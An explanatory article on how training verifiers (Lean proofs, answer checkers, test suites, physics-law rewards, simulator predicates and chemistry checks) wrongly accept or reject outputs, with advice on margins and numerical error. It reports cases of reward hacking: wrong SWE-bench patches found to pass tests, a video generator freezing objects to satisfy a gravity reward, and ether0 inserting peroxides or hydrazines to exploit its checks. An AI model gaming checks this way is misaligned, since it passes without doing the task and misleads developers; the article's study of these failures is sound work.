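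Formal statements of new theorems are harder to check than that of the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib often lacks the definitions they need. According to the Xena post, stating the Hodge conjecture took more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. An AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. The post argues that the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it. That is reasonable for a theorem mathematicians already believe, since a garbled version would probably be false, but it is much less reassuring for a new claim.

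A proof can also be valid and properly stated but establish a smaller result. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code in October 2026, the code for about 38 did not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI had never claimed it did. One paper announced a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, while the Lean code proved one of the paper's corollaries.

In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI presented its October results as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise the review. A committee of five reviewed the claim that the quantum version of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies physicists' account of the strong nuclear force, exists in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether a formal proof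 is valid. People still had to judge whether the theorem is the one announced, which the paper calls "the hard question".

The formal theorem that OpenAI put forward was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Douglas and colleagues also compared the definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal argument with the informal one. They concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. A kernel would have accepted a valid proof of either theorem, and it cannot detect missing credit because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the idea.

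A training run may use thousands of formal statements, too many for a committee to examine. If a model translates the statements into formal language, it introduces errors too. Gupta and Joshi cite a pipeline that translates a model's answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Its precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is 84.5%. Kernel bugs are far too rare to explain the 15.5% that are wrong, so the translation is the likely cause.

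### Answer checkers

Most mathematics training checks only the final answer. Suppose the answer key has "0.5" and a model writes a page of working that ends "so the probability is 1/2". The checker first extracts the answer, usually by looking for a box or a set phrase, then normalises it by removing spaces, units and formatting commands. Finally, it tests whether the answer is equivalent to the key by comparing the text, comparing the numbers within a tolerance, or using an algebra program to check whether the two expressions are equal. Because the checker ignores the working, it also accepts a correct guess.

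The most common error is rejecting a correct answer. Gupta and Joshi report that Huang and colleagues measured several rule-based checkers on mathematics and found a precision of at least 0.99. Average recall, the share of correct answers that a checker accepts, was 0.86 to 0.93. Given 1,000 answers, half of them correct, a checker with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.90 would accept 450 correct answers and about five wrong ones, and reject 50 correct ones, for a J of 0.89. On general-science questions, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58, probably because the answers are less often a single number.

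Another study in the survey, by Cai and colleagues, compared a rule-based checker with a language-model judge on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The rules rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. These figures give a J of 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the judge. But a checker can still reject many correct answers. Xu and colleagues examined 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. Most of those differed from the key only in language, formatting or notation.

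A checker's verdicts can depend heavily on how developers configure it. In an audit by Xin (also in Gupta and Joshi's survey), four configurations of widely used checkers judged the same rewritten reference answers, all certified as mathematically identical to the originals. The most lenient configuration accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the strictest 53.8%. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on 49.9% of them. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures on answers it was supposed to handle. *Tulu 3* reports that how answers are extracted could also shift a model's score on a mathematics benchmark by up to 10 points.

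Xin also found a false positive in one checker, which always accepts an answer that is off by one when the reference answer is 10,000 or more. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 would produce this error. That tolerance is sensible for a physical measurement but wrong for a counting problem, where only the exact number is correct.

The answer key can be wrong or incomplete. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Zhu and Kang set out to build a dataset of deliberately wrong labels from answers that a checker had marked as incorrect, but 16.4% of those answers were right. In a sample of questions asking for a database query, 62% had annotation errors.

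A person with the answer key would see that 1/2 equals 0.5, so a person is often the better judge of a single awkward answer. A program's mistakes repeat, however, which makes them easier to fix. Once someone notices that a stray full stop causes a rejection, one line of code can fix every such case, including those nobody has looked at. A tired grader's mistakes can't be fixed this way. The drawback of repetition is that mistaken rejections tend to cluster on the same prompts. In another of Xin's studies, errors on eight answers to one prompt had a correlation of 0.53, although Gupta and Joshi caution that the difficulty of the prompts may explain part of it.

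### Test suites

Suppose a function is meant to identify leap years and its test suite checks 2023, 2024 and 2025. A function that returns "yes" for every multiple of four passes, although 1900 was not a leap year. Adding 1900 to the suite exposes the mistake, but no finite list covers every input, so test suites usually err by accepting bad code.

Researchers have measured how many wrong programs a test suite misses by writing more tests. Gupta and Joshi cite Liu and colleagues, who in 2023 expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, 80-fold. Models' measured success fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%. The reference solutions supplied with the exercises were also wrong in 11% of cases.

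Longer suites can reject correct programs. Zhang compared the original tests for MBPP, another collection of basic programming problems, with an extended set. The original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that the extended tests rejected, but on inspection only about half of that 15.3% were wrong. If all the other rejections were correct, the original tests accepted roughly 8% of wrong programs, and relying on the extended tests would have nearly doubled that estimate.

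Larger tasks leave more room for error. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real issues in open-source projects and uses each project's tests to decide whether the fix works. Gupta and Joshi also report a study by Rajan in which an automated attacker searched for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed. It found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks on the first attempt and for 28.5% after repeated attempts. These figures measure how often a deliberate search can find a wrong patch that passes, not how often the patches a model ordinarily submits are false positives. The success rate of a deliberate search is arguably more relevant to training, since training is also a search for whatever passes.

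Tests can also be too strict. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI examined SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated each flagged task and judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five experienced software engineers separately reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and no longer recommends using it.

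Some of these tests require a particular implementation that isn't specified in the prompt, so they fail code that follows the prompt correctly. Some prompts omit a requirement that the hidden tests enforce, and others steer the model towards the wrong behaviour. These problems arise largely because developers of open-source projects write tests to confirm a specific bug fix, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and don't intend them to recognise every other good fix.

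The audit also found tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this fault, low coverage, as the main one in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents' review did so in 4.1%. The true share may be higher than 9.4%, because nobody examined the 445 unflagged tasks as closely, and a wrong patch that passes leaves no failure to investigate.

OpenAI's figures suggest that models often pass broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solves every sound task. Either the tests were too weak to reject those solutions, or the model produced details missing from the prompt, perhaps because it had seen the original fix during training.

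Reading the code is not obviously safer than running such tests, since the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed many planted defects. However, a good reviewer may notice a wrong assumption that no test covers, and a project's maintainers usually require more of code than that it pass the tests.

### Which way a check errs

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on the type of verifier. The cases above suggest a reason. A check that compares an output with one example of success, such as an answer key or a developer's particular bug fix, tends to reject good outputs that look different. A check that samples an output's behaviour tends to accept bad outputs that behave well on the sample. Test suites can combine both kinds of check, which is why SWE-Bench Pro has some tests that are too strict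 and others that are too weak. Formal statements can also err either way. A missing condition may make a theorem false, so that no proof can pass, while a missing part of the conclusion makes the theorem easier to prove.

Who writes the tests matters because people and models make different mistakes. Open-source developers know what their own fix looks like and may not imagine another. In Rajan's study, language models made a cruder mistake. When they wrote new tests to close gaps in existing suites, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution. Using those tests would have replaced false positives with false negatives. Running the tests on a known good solution exposes this fault at once, but finding tests that are too lenient requires convincing wrong solutions, which are harder to obtain.

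## Simulators and physical-law checks

Many outputs have no answer key or test suite but still have to obey physics. A program can use physics to label them in two ways. In the first, a simulator predicts what an output would do and a rule scores the result, as in Li and colleagues' test of whether generated objects stay upright. The second is a law check, which tests whether the output itself breaks a known physical relation. For example, in a video of a falling ball, the ball should gain the same amount of speed in every frame.

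Obeying a physical law is necessary but not sufficient for a video to be good. A video of free fall is bad if the acceleration isn't constant, but the acceleration is also constant when a ball falls at a fifth of the right rate or never moves.

With perfect measurement, a law check produces no false negatives, and its J is the share of bad outputs that break the law. If 60% of a model's bad videos show uneven acceleration, J is 0.6. Training against the check should remove those videos first, leaving the bad videos that obey the law, so J falls towards zero even though the check is unchanged.

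A simulator with a goal test can come closer to a sufficient condition. If an object comes to rest upright in an accurate simulation, it can stand, but the test doesn't show whether the object matches the picture it was made from.

### Constant acceleration as a reward

Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, used a law check to train Open-Sora, an openly available video generator. Their method, NewtonRewards, covers free fall, horizontal and angled throws, and sliding up or down a ramp. In each case the forces on the object stay constant, so its acceleration does too. The team first fine-tuned the generator on 50,000 simulated clips of these motions and then applied the check:

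1. The generator produces a two-second clip of 32 frames.
2. RAFT, a separate neural network, estimates how far each point of the image moves between one frame and the next. This estimate, the optical flow $\phi_t$, stands in for velocity.
3. A program computes the residual $\phi_{t+1} - 2\phi_t + \phi_{t-1}$, which is the latest change in velocity minus the one before it. Under constant acceleration the two changes are equal and the residual is zero.
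4. The squared residual becomes a penalty, and training adjusts the generator to reduce it.

If the image of a ball moves 2, 5 and 8 pixels over three successive intervals, the residual is 8 − 10 + 2 = 0. If it moves 2, 5 and 6 pixels, the residual is −2 and the penalty is 4. But the penalty is also zero for a ball that moves 2, 2.5 and 3 pixels, or one that doesn't move at all. If a script ranked clips by this penalty to make preference pairs, it would never rank another clip above a motionless one.

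When Le and colleagues trained on this penalty alone, objects slowed down or vanished. The table compares that version with the original model and with the full method, which adds a second reward. The last column shows how much the object's acceleration differs from that in a simulated reference clip.

| Model | Average motion | Vertical residual | Horizontal residual | Acceleration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
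| Before the rewards | 0.1017 | 0.00114 | 0.00051 | 3.32 |
| Constant acceleration only | 0.0339 | 0.00033 | 0.00099 | 2.53 |
| Both rewards | 0.0714 | 0.00051 | 0.00019 | 3.04 |

Using the first reward alone cut average motion by two thirds. This version has the lowest vertical residual and the lowest acceleration error in the table, probably because an object that hardly moves cannot jitter. However, its horizontal residual nearly doubled, so reducing motion was not an especially good way to satisfy the check.

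The second reward, which Le and colleagues call conservation of mass, compares the generated clip with a simulated reference clip and does not measure mass. V-JEPA 2, a network pretrained on video, converts both clips into lists of numbers, and the reward penalises the difference between them. If the ball vanishes, the lists diverge and the penalty grows. The reference clip works much like an answer key, and every prompt needs one. By itself, this reward improved the original model by an average of 0.25% across five measures of position, shape and motion. The two rewards together improved it by 9.75%.

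The version with vanishing objects also beat the original model on all five measures, by an average of 8.10%. Judging by these scores alone, the two versions differed only modestly, but anyone watching the clips could see that the ball had disappeared. Le and colleagues argue, however, that human judges cannot tell precisely how well a video obeys a physical law unless the violation is gross. A labeller would probably not notice a residual of two pixels by eye.

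The full method may still suppress some motion, since average motion remained 30% below the original model's. Part of that drop could be a correction, because velocity error also fell by 5.87%. On 361 real videos of falling objects, the reported average improvement was 4.15%, but most of it came from greater overlap between the generated and real objects. That overlap rose from 0.0198 to 0.0235, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The other four measures improved by about 1.5% on average.

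### Errors in the measurement

Even if the law is exact, the velocities are RAFT estimates and contain errors. Each residual combines three flow estimates and counts the middle one twice. If their errors are independent and typically 0.1 pixels, the residual's error is typically $\sqrt{1+4+1} \times 0.1$, or about 0.24 pixels. A perfect clip therefore won't score exactly zero, so a program that turns the residual into a pass or fail needs a tolerance. A tolerance that is too tight will reject good clips, and one that is too loose will accept bad ones.

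The law also has to apply to the scene. Le and colleagues assume a fixed camera and a still background, because a moving camera would shift every point in the image. Landings are also a problem, because an object's acceleration changes abruptly on impact. An object dropped from 1.5 metres, the greatest height in the free-fall training clips, lands after about 0.55 seconds, and the clips last two seconds, so a correct clip would presumably be penalised for the landing.

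The formula seems to favour still clips because it compares the flow at fixed points in the frame instead of following the object. At a point the ball has just left, the flow drops suddenly to zero, which produces a residual even if the ball falls correctly, while a frozen clip has no such residual.

The check also does not test whether gravity has the right strength. In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) asked six video generators to continue a picture of a ball about to drop. They calculated the effective gravity from the height $h$ and fall time $t$ as $2h/t^2$. The generators' averages ranged from 1.51 to 2.27 metres per second squared, compared with 9.81 on Earth. One generator averaged 1.81, at which a ball takes 1.49 seconds to fall two metres instead of 0.64. That ball would still pass Le and colleagues' check if its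 acceleration were constant.

A generated video has no known distance scale or reliable time scale, so a program can't check gravity just by testing for an acceleration of 9.81 m/s². A low value might mean only that the clip plays in slow motion. Thozhiyoor and colleagues tried to correct for this by speeding up all of a model's clips by the same factor. This raised one model's average from 1.81 to 10.24 m/s², close to the right value, but individual clips still ranged from 1.76 to 49.15 m/s², so slow playback can't be the whole explanation.

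They then designed a test that needs no units. Two identical balls fall from different heights in the same clip, and the fall times should satisfy

$$\frac{t_1^2}{t_2^2} = \frac{h_1}{h_2}$$

If one ball starts four times as high as the other, it should take twice as long to land. This ratio doesn't depend on scale, frame rate or the strength of gravity. The generators deviated systematically from it, which is strong evidence of a real fault. That independence also means the test can't check whether the balls fall at the right speed, so a clip with the Moon's gravity would pass.

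The tracking software can also fail. Thozhiyoor and colleagues manually reviewed results above 50 metres per second squared and discarded those caused by tracking failures. This check is sensible, but it cannot catch failures that produce plausible values.

One remedy is to let the check withhold a verdict. The system in *VeriPhy* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) converts a prompt into a list of physical claims before it analyzes the video. For a ball bouncing off a wall, the claims might be that both are present, that the ball does not pass through the wall, and that the sound of the impact coincides with contact. The system then gathers evidence with tracking, counting and sound-detection tools, and marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unknown. It labels the clip implausible if any claim is contradicted, and abstains if none is contradicted but at least one is unknown. A script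 that builds preference pairs could drop the clips on which the system abstains, as it already drops ties.

The system found 228 of the 304 flaws that people had recorded in 149 clips. The same underlying vision-language model found 222 when asked about each clip in a single prompt, so the full system hardly improved detection. Its main benefit is that it records the evidence for each verdict, which a person can inspect. Xu and colleagues developed the system on these clips and counted only the flaws it found, so the figures don't show how often it would reject a good video.

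### Rules that read a simulator's state

Measurement is much less of a problem in a simulator, because the program already records where everything is. Robotics researchers use this information to write goal predicates, which are true-or-false tests on the final state of a task. For "put the bowl on the plate", a predicate might require the bowl to touch the plate and the bowl's centre to lie within a few centimetres of the plate's centre.

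The test takes almost no compute to run, so developers use it in several ways. Wan and colleagues describe MimicGen, which adapts a few human demonstrations to thousands of new object positions and keeps only the attempts that pass. SimpleVLA-RL uses the pass-or-fail result as its only reward. A robot policy that started from one demonstration per task reached near-perfect performance in simulation.

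A goal predicate checks only the final state, so a robot that knocks over a glass on the way to the plate still passes. Temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order and timing of events, can cover the whole run. One version gives each run a margin that is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it doesn't.

Wan and colleagues give the example of a rule that a gripper must close within 0.25 metres of a table. The margin is 0.25 minus the distance at which the gripper closes:

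| Distance at closing | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | +0.20 | Pass |
| 0.10 m | +0.15 | Pass |
| 0.20 m | +0.05 | Pass |
| 0.30 m | −0.05 | Fail |

The margin is the lowest value at any moment for a rule that must hold throughout a run, and the highest for a rule that must hold at least once. Suppose the gripper's distance from the table is 0.10, 0.20 and then 0.30 metres. The rule "always stay within 0.25 metres" has a margin of −0.05, and the rule "come within 0.25 metres at some point" has a margin of +0.15.

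Unlike a goal predicate, the margin can rank two failed runs. It also ranks two successful runs, which can be a mistake. The rule requires the gripper to close within 0.25 metres, and it may not matter whether it does so at 0.05 or 0.20. A pair made from those two runs would teach the robot to work as close to the table as possible. The script should treat both runs as equally good unless a larger safety margin is valuable in itself.

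Rules about what must not happen have the same weakness as the constant-acceleration check, because doing nothing satisfies them. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh et al., 2026) defines ten rule templates for household robots. One requires a robot that has grasped an object to hold it steadily until release. Another forbids a robot that has touched raw food from touching clean items until it has been sanitised. A robot that never picks anything up breaks neither rule. *SafeManip* therefore divides the number of violations by the number of times a rule applied, and reports task success separately.

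*MANIGUARD* (2026) tested seven robot policies on 90 simulated tasks and found that successful runs could still contain safety violations, and that policies with higher success rates were not necessarily safer. A label meant to reflect both success and safety therefore needs a check for each. *MANIGUARD* also records which rule a robot has broken at each step, so a script could pair two runs at the point where one went wrong.

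A failed law check is good evidence that an output is bad, but some robot checks can provide good evidence that a plan is safe. A reachability check computes every position the robot could reach while following a plan, allowing for errors in its control. If none of those positions touches an obstacle, the plan is safe, provided that the model of the robot's motion and the obstacle positions are right. Wan and colleagues note that the calculation is conservative by design, so it can reject a safe plan.

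All these rules are much harder to apply to a physical robot. A physics engine gives an object's exact position, but a camera allows only an estimate, and the robot's arm may block the view. If the gripper closes 0.26 metres from the table and the estimate is three centimetres too low, the run wrongly passes. Wan and colleagues say this is why goal predicates work only in simulation, and that pretrained vision-language models have become the usual replacement on real robots.

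Developers can allow for sensor error by comparing the system's estimates with known distances and finding the error that 95% of cases stay below. If that error is 3 cm, the program can accept runs with a margin above 3 cm, reject those below −3 cm and leave the rest unlabelled. Wan and colleagues warn that such guarantees hold only while new runs resemble the ones used for calibration, and training a policy against the check changes the runs.

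### A simulator that writes the answer key

A simulator can also work out answers in advance. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues, 2026) describes Sim2Reason, a method that uses one to create physics problems for language models. Sim2Reason randomly connects blocks, pulleys, ramps and other parts into a scene and simulates it in MuJoCo, the physics engine Li and colleagues used. A template then turns the scene into a question, such as how fast block A is moving after three seconds. The model receives the reward if its answer is within 5% of the simulated value, which allows for the simulator's numerical approximations.

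The simulator runs before the model answers, so during training the verifier is an ordinary answer checker. Like other such checkers, it accepts right answers reached by wrong reasoning. For example, when a block rests on a movable wedge, a model can treat the two as one solid object and still get the right number for some questions.

The program removes one part of the scene at a time, or replaces a joint with a rigid connection, and simulates the scene again. If the answer stays the same, it discards the question. It also cuts a recording short when acceleration spikes, for instance when a block hits a pulley, because the question does not describe that event.

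The shortcut filter removed only about 15% of the questions, but it made training much more effective. A 3-billion-parameter model solved 5.68% of mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad before training, 7.14% after training on unfiltered questions and 13.15% after training on filtered ones. Even if every answer in the unfiltered set were correct, the set would still be poor training data, because the model could be rewarded for using the wrong physics on some questions.

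The gains were fairly consistent across model sizes. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family improved from 19.8% to 25.2%, and a newer 30-billion-parameter model from 35.6% to 40.0%. The paper's abstract gives gains of 5 to 10 percentage points, but its results show 4.3 to 7.5. The olympiad set has only 77 problems, so a gain of 4.4 points is about three or four more correct answers.

Tests whose problems and answers did not come from the simulator also support the result, so this evidence is independent of the training labels. The 32-billion-parameter model improved from 34.38% to 52.28% on the mechanics problems in JEEBench, which is drawn from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and gained about three points on each of two other physics benchmarks.

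The result also depends on how developers use the simulator's answers. When Prabhudesai and colleagues instead trained the 32-billion-parameter model to imitate 200,000 solutions from stronger models, its olympiad score fell from 19.8% to 15.9%. They suspect that imitation moved the model too far from its starting point and caused it to lose general skills.

### Exact and learned checks in chemistry

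A program can calculate some chemical properties exactly but can only predict many others. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025), Narayanan, Bou and colleagues at FutureHouse combined exact and predictive checks to train ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model that answers questions with molecules. The model was trained on 640,730 problems and wrote its molecules in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures.

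| Task | What the model must supply | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | Any molecule with a given formula | Atom count |
| Functional group | A molecule with a given formula and certain groups of atoms | Atom count and search for the groups |
| Completion | The missing part of a molecule | Test that the whole molecule is valid |
| Name or description | The matching structure | Comparison with the recorded structure |
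| Reaction prediction | The main product of a reaction | Exact match with the recorded product |
| Elucidation | The structure of a natural compound | Similarity of at least 0.7 to the recorded structure |
| Solubility edit | A more or less soluble version of a molecule | Learned prediction of solubility, plus coded constraints |
| Retrosynthesis | A one-step reaction that makes a target molecule | Learned prediction of the product, plus a catalogue search |
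| Multiple choice | The molecule with a property such as a scent or low toxicity | Match with the experimental answer |

The atom count is exact, but matching it is only a necessary condition for a useful molecule. Ethanol and dimethyl ether are very different substances, yet both have the formula C₂H₆O, so both would pass. The check is enough if the task is to write any molecule with that formula, but a chemist would usually want more than a matching formula.

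The two tasks that use learned predictions make up about 29% of the problems. For solubility, a neural network called KDESol estimates how well the new molecule dissolves in water. No experiment confirms the estimate, so a high score shows that ether0's molecules have the intended solubility according to KDESol, which is only indirect evidence that they would dissolve as intended.

For retrosynthesis, another network, Molecular Transformer, grades the policy's answers by predicting what the proposed ingredients would produce. Narayanan and colleagues also tested it on reaction prediction, where predictions can be checked against recorded products, and it was right 64.1% of the time. Ether0, the policy it graded, reached 70% on the same test, so the policy became better at predicting reactions than its grader. The 64.1% doesn't measure the grader's accuracy on retrosynthesis, which involves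 different reactions, but an error rate of about a third is a reason to doubt its labels. It can accept ingredients that would make something else or reject ingredients that would work.

For properties that no program can predict well, the team used multiple-choice questions about molecules that laboratories had already tested. The labels are much more reliable, but the model cannot propose new molecules. Laboratory data are also scarce, and these questions make up only about 2.5% of the total.

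### Undesirable molecules and lost abilities

Early versions of ether0's checks were easy to exploit. If a formula required more oxygen, the model could insert a peroxide, a group with two linked oxygen atoms that is often unstable. To make a molecule more soluble, it could add a hydrazine, a group with two linked nitrogen atoms. Narayanan and colleagues tried hand-written rules, machine-learning models and an existing score for drug-like molecules, but the model could exploit all of them in this way.

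They then built a plausibility check from a reference collection of molecules that chemists had made. The program breaks each proposed molecule into its rings and the neighbourhoods that extend two bonds from each atom. It accepts the molecule only if every piece appears in the collection. This cautious rule rejects good molecules that contain a new kind of ring. It can also accept a molecule that nobody could make, if all its pieces are familiar.

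Even with this check, ether0 produced too many molecules with nitro groups. Nitro groups are common in chemistry, so they belong in the reference collection, but drug designers prefer to avoid them. The team listed six undesirable features: nitro groups, peroxides, hydrazines, charged amines, multiple thiol bonds, and saturated chains of seven or more carbon atoms.

The team used the list at two stages. They first trained separate specialist models, whose correct answers became training examples for a single general model. They removed examples with the listed features for four tasks, but not for the completion task, where too few would have remained. In the last 50 of the general model's 434 reinforcement-learning steps, correct answers without those features earned a bonus in tasks that used the plausibility check. A correct answer with a nitro group therefore scored lower than one with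 no listed features, but higher than a wrong answer. The list turned chemists' judgment into a rule that a program could apply to every molecule, but the rule covers only the problems the chemists had noticed and listed.

The training also removed most of the model's ability to follow general instructions and hold a conversation, because none of the checks rewarded either. Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025) write in the announcement of *ether0* that the model "doesn't hold a conversation". They also found that its written reasoning became stranger as training continued, mixing languages and inventing words such as "reductamol". Some chemists found the reasoning too strange to be useful.

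The reward depended only on the answer and its format, so it did not discourage this. The team used a language model to remove badly written reasoning from the examples for the general model, which improved both the reasoning and the test scores. That filter removed Arabic characters, but Cyrillic ones appeared during the next round of reinforcement learning. The team then added a rule that searched the examples for more than 20 writing systems.

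## Checking that the verifier computes what it claims

A simulator or an answer checker can mislabel outputs because its rule is wrong or because the program implements the rule incorrectly. Verification checks only for the second problem. Oberkampf and Trucano (2002), in *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, describe it as comparing a program's results with known solutions.

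Engineers divide verification into two parts, following definitions like those in *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Code verification uses problems with known answers to find mistakes in the program. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in a result whose exact value is unknown. Both matter for labels, because a coding mistake can affect every pair, while numerical error mostly affects pairs with close scores.

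### Working backwards from a known answer

Suppose a program computes the steady temperature $u(x)$ along a metal rod of length 1 whose ends stay at zero degrees. The equation is

$$-k\,u''(x) = Q(x)$$

where $k$ is the rod's conductivity and $Q$ is the heat supplied at each point. The program divides the rod into intervals of length $h$ and replaces $u''$ with $(u_{i-1} - 2u_i + u_{i+1})/h^2$. The resulting error should shrink in proportion to $h^2$, so halving the intervals should divide it by about four.

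This rod is simple enough to solve by hand, but most realistic equations have no known exact solution to compare with. The method of manufactured solutions gets around this by choosing the answer first:

1. Choose a smooth solution, such as $u = \sin(\pi x)$.
2. Substitute it into the equation. With $k = 1$, this gives the source term $Q = \pi^2 \sin(\pi x)$.
3. Give the program this $Q$ and run it on a series of finer and finer grids.
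4. Compare each result with $\sin(\pi x)$ and check that the error shrinks at the expected rate.

The table shows the error at the middle of the rod, where the exact temperature is 1. In the faulty program, the conductivity is mistyped as 1.01 instead of 1.

| Intervals | Error, correct program | Error, faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.0530 | +0.0426 |
| 8 | +0.0130 | +0.0029 |
| 16 | +0.0032 | −0.0067 |
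| 32 | +0.0008 | −0.0091 |

The correct program's error falls by a factor of about four at each step. With eight intervals, the faulty program is more accurate because its mistake partly cancels the error from the coarse grid, so anyone who tested only at eight intervals would have kept the wrong program. On finer grids, the faulty program's error levels off near −0.01.

Roy's *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* recommends checking how fast the error shrinks. It ranks this check above asking an expert whether the output looks right, measuring the error on a single problem, or checking only that the error shrinks.

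The manufactured solution doesn't have to be physically realistic. Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, chooses $A + \sin(x - Ct)$ before choosing an equation, then uses it to test two equations by deriving a source term for each. But the solution must exercise every term. A temperature that rose in a straight line would have $u'' = 0$, so the conductivity would drop out and the test would miss the typing mistake. Roy gives the real example of flow between two parallel plates, one of which is moving. The velocity changes linearly across the gap, so a test on this flow can't reveal a mistake in the diffusion term.

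Salari and Knupp's *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* describes a blind test of the method. Knupp planted mistakes in a fluid-flow program that Salari had written, and Salari then looked for them. According to Roache, the 21 cases included ten mistakes that would affect accuracy, and the method caught all ten. It generally misses mistakes that only make a program slower.

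The method is also harder to apply when the solution has sudden jumps. Roy called this an open research issue, and Roache describes later work that extends the method to shock waves. This probably affects the physics engines that label robot runs and 3D objects, because an object's velocity changes abruptly when it hits the floor. Developers can still test contact on simple cases with known answers, such as a block on a ramp, which should start to slide when the tangent of the ramp's angle exceeds the coefficient of friction.

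Developers who use someone else's simulator shouldn't assume that its makers have verified it. Roache reports that Roy revisited the question in 2015 and concluded that users generally can't assume this of commercial, open-source or government programs. Roy warns that comparing two simulators is a weak substitute for verification, because both may be unverified and may share a flawed algorithm. Li and colleagues repeated their stability test in a second simulator and the models ranked in the same order, which is useful evidence but doesn't verify either program.

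### The numerical error in a score

Even a correct program gives only an approximate score. If the grid is fine enough, the score $f$ on a grid with spacing $h$ is roughly

$$f \approx f_{\text{exact}} + C h^p$$

where $p$ is the order of accuracy. The exact score, $C$ and $p$ are all unknown, so an engineer needs results from three grids. Let $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ be the scores from the finest grid to the coarsest, with the spacing growing by a factor $r$ each time. Then

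$$p = \frac{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{f_3 - f_2}{f_2 - f_1}\right)}{\ln r}, \qquad f_{\text{exact}} \approx f_1 + \frac{f_1 - f_2}{r^p - 1}$$

The first formula gives the observed order of accuracy. The second, Richardson extrapolation, estimates the score on an infinitely fine grid.

The difference between two grids is a poor measure of error by itself. In Roy's example, a 5% difference corresponds to an error of about 0.71% for a third-order method when the spacing halves, but about 9.1% for a first-order method when the spacing changes by a factor of 1.5. Roache proposed the grid convergence index (GCI) in 1994, in *Perspective*, to give engineers a uniform way to report such studies. It allows for both the order and the spacing:

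$$\text{GCI} = \frac{F_s}{r^p - 1}\left|\frac{f_2 - f_1}{f_1}\right|$$

The result is an error band around the finest-grid score, expressed as a fraction of that score. According to Roy, a safety factor $F_s$ of 1 gives only 50% confidence that the exact score lies within the band. Roache recommends 1.25 if three grids give an observed order that matches the theoretical one, and 3 if there are only two grids. No safety factor is reliable if the grids are much too coarse. Phillips and Roy (2014) note that Richardson extrapolation is accurate only on sufficiently fine grids.

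NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on a NASA website, works through an example for an engine inlet. The score is pressure recovery, a measure of how much of the air's pressure survives the trip through the inlet. It came out as 0.97050 on the finest grid, 0.96854 at twice the spacing and 0.96178 at four times the spacing. The calculation is then

$$p = \frac{\ln(0.00676/0.00196)}{\ln 2} = 1.786, \qquad f_{\text{exact}} \approx 0.97050 + \frac{0.00196}{2^{1.786} - 1} = 0.97130$$

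$$\text{GCI} = \frac{1.25}{2^{1.786} - 1} \times \frac{0.00196}{0.97050} = 0.103\%$$

The error band on the finest-grid score is about ±0.001. The theoretical order of convergence was 2, and the tutorial suggests that uneven grid spacing, shock waves or the turbulence model may explain why the observed order differed.

The tutorial also checks whether the grids are fine enough by comparing the index for the two finer grids with the index for the two coarser ones. Adjusted for the spacing, the ratio is 1.002, where 1 would be ideal. But this check is weaker than it looks, because $p$ comes from the same three scores. The ratio therefore always reduces to $f_1/f_2$, which will be close to 1 whenever the two finer grids give similar scores. Comparing the observed order with the theoretical one is a better test.

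### Close scores and unreliable labels

Suppose a second inlet scores 0.9712 on the finest grid, with the same error band. It beats the first by 0.0007, which is less than the numerical uncertainty of either score. A script would normally label the second inlet as preferred, but the scores don't reliably support that label, so the script should treat the pair as a tie. A gap slightly above 0.001 isn't safe either, because one score may be too low and the other too high. The gap has to exceed 0.002 to rule out a reversal within the two bands. Error bands give developers a better basis for choosing a minimum margin than trying several values and seeing which trains the best model.

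The rule can be too cautious for similar designs, whose errors often have the same sign and partly cancel in the comparison. An engineer can check this by running both designs on all three grids and comparing the gap between them. If the second inlet leads by 0.00052, then 0.00066, then 0.00070 as the grid gets finer, the lead is settling at about 0.0007 and the ranking is probably right.

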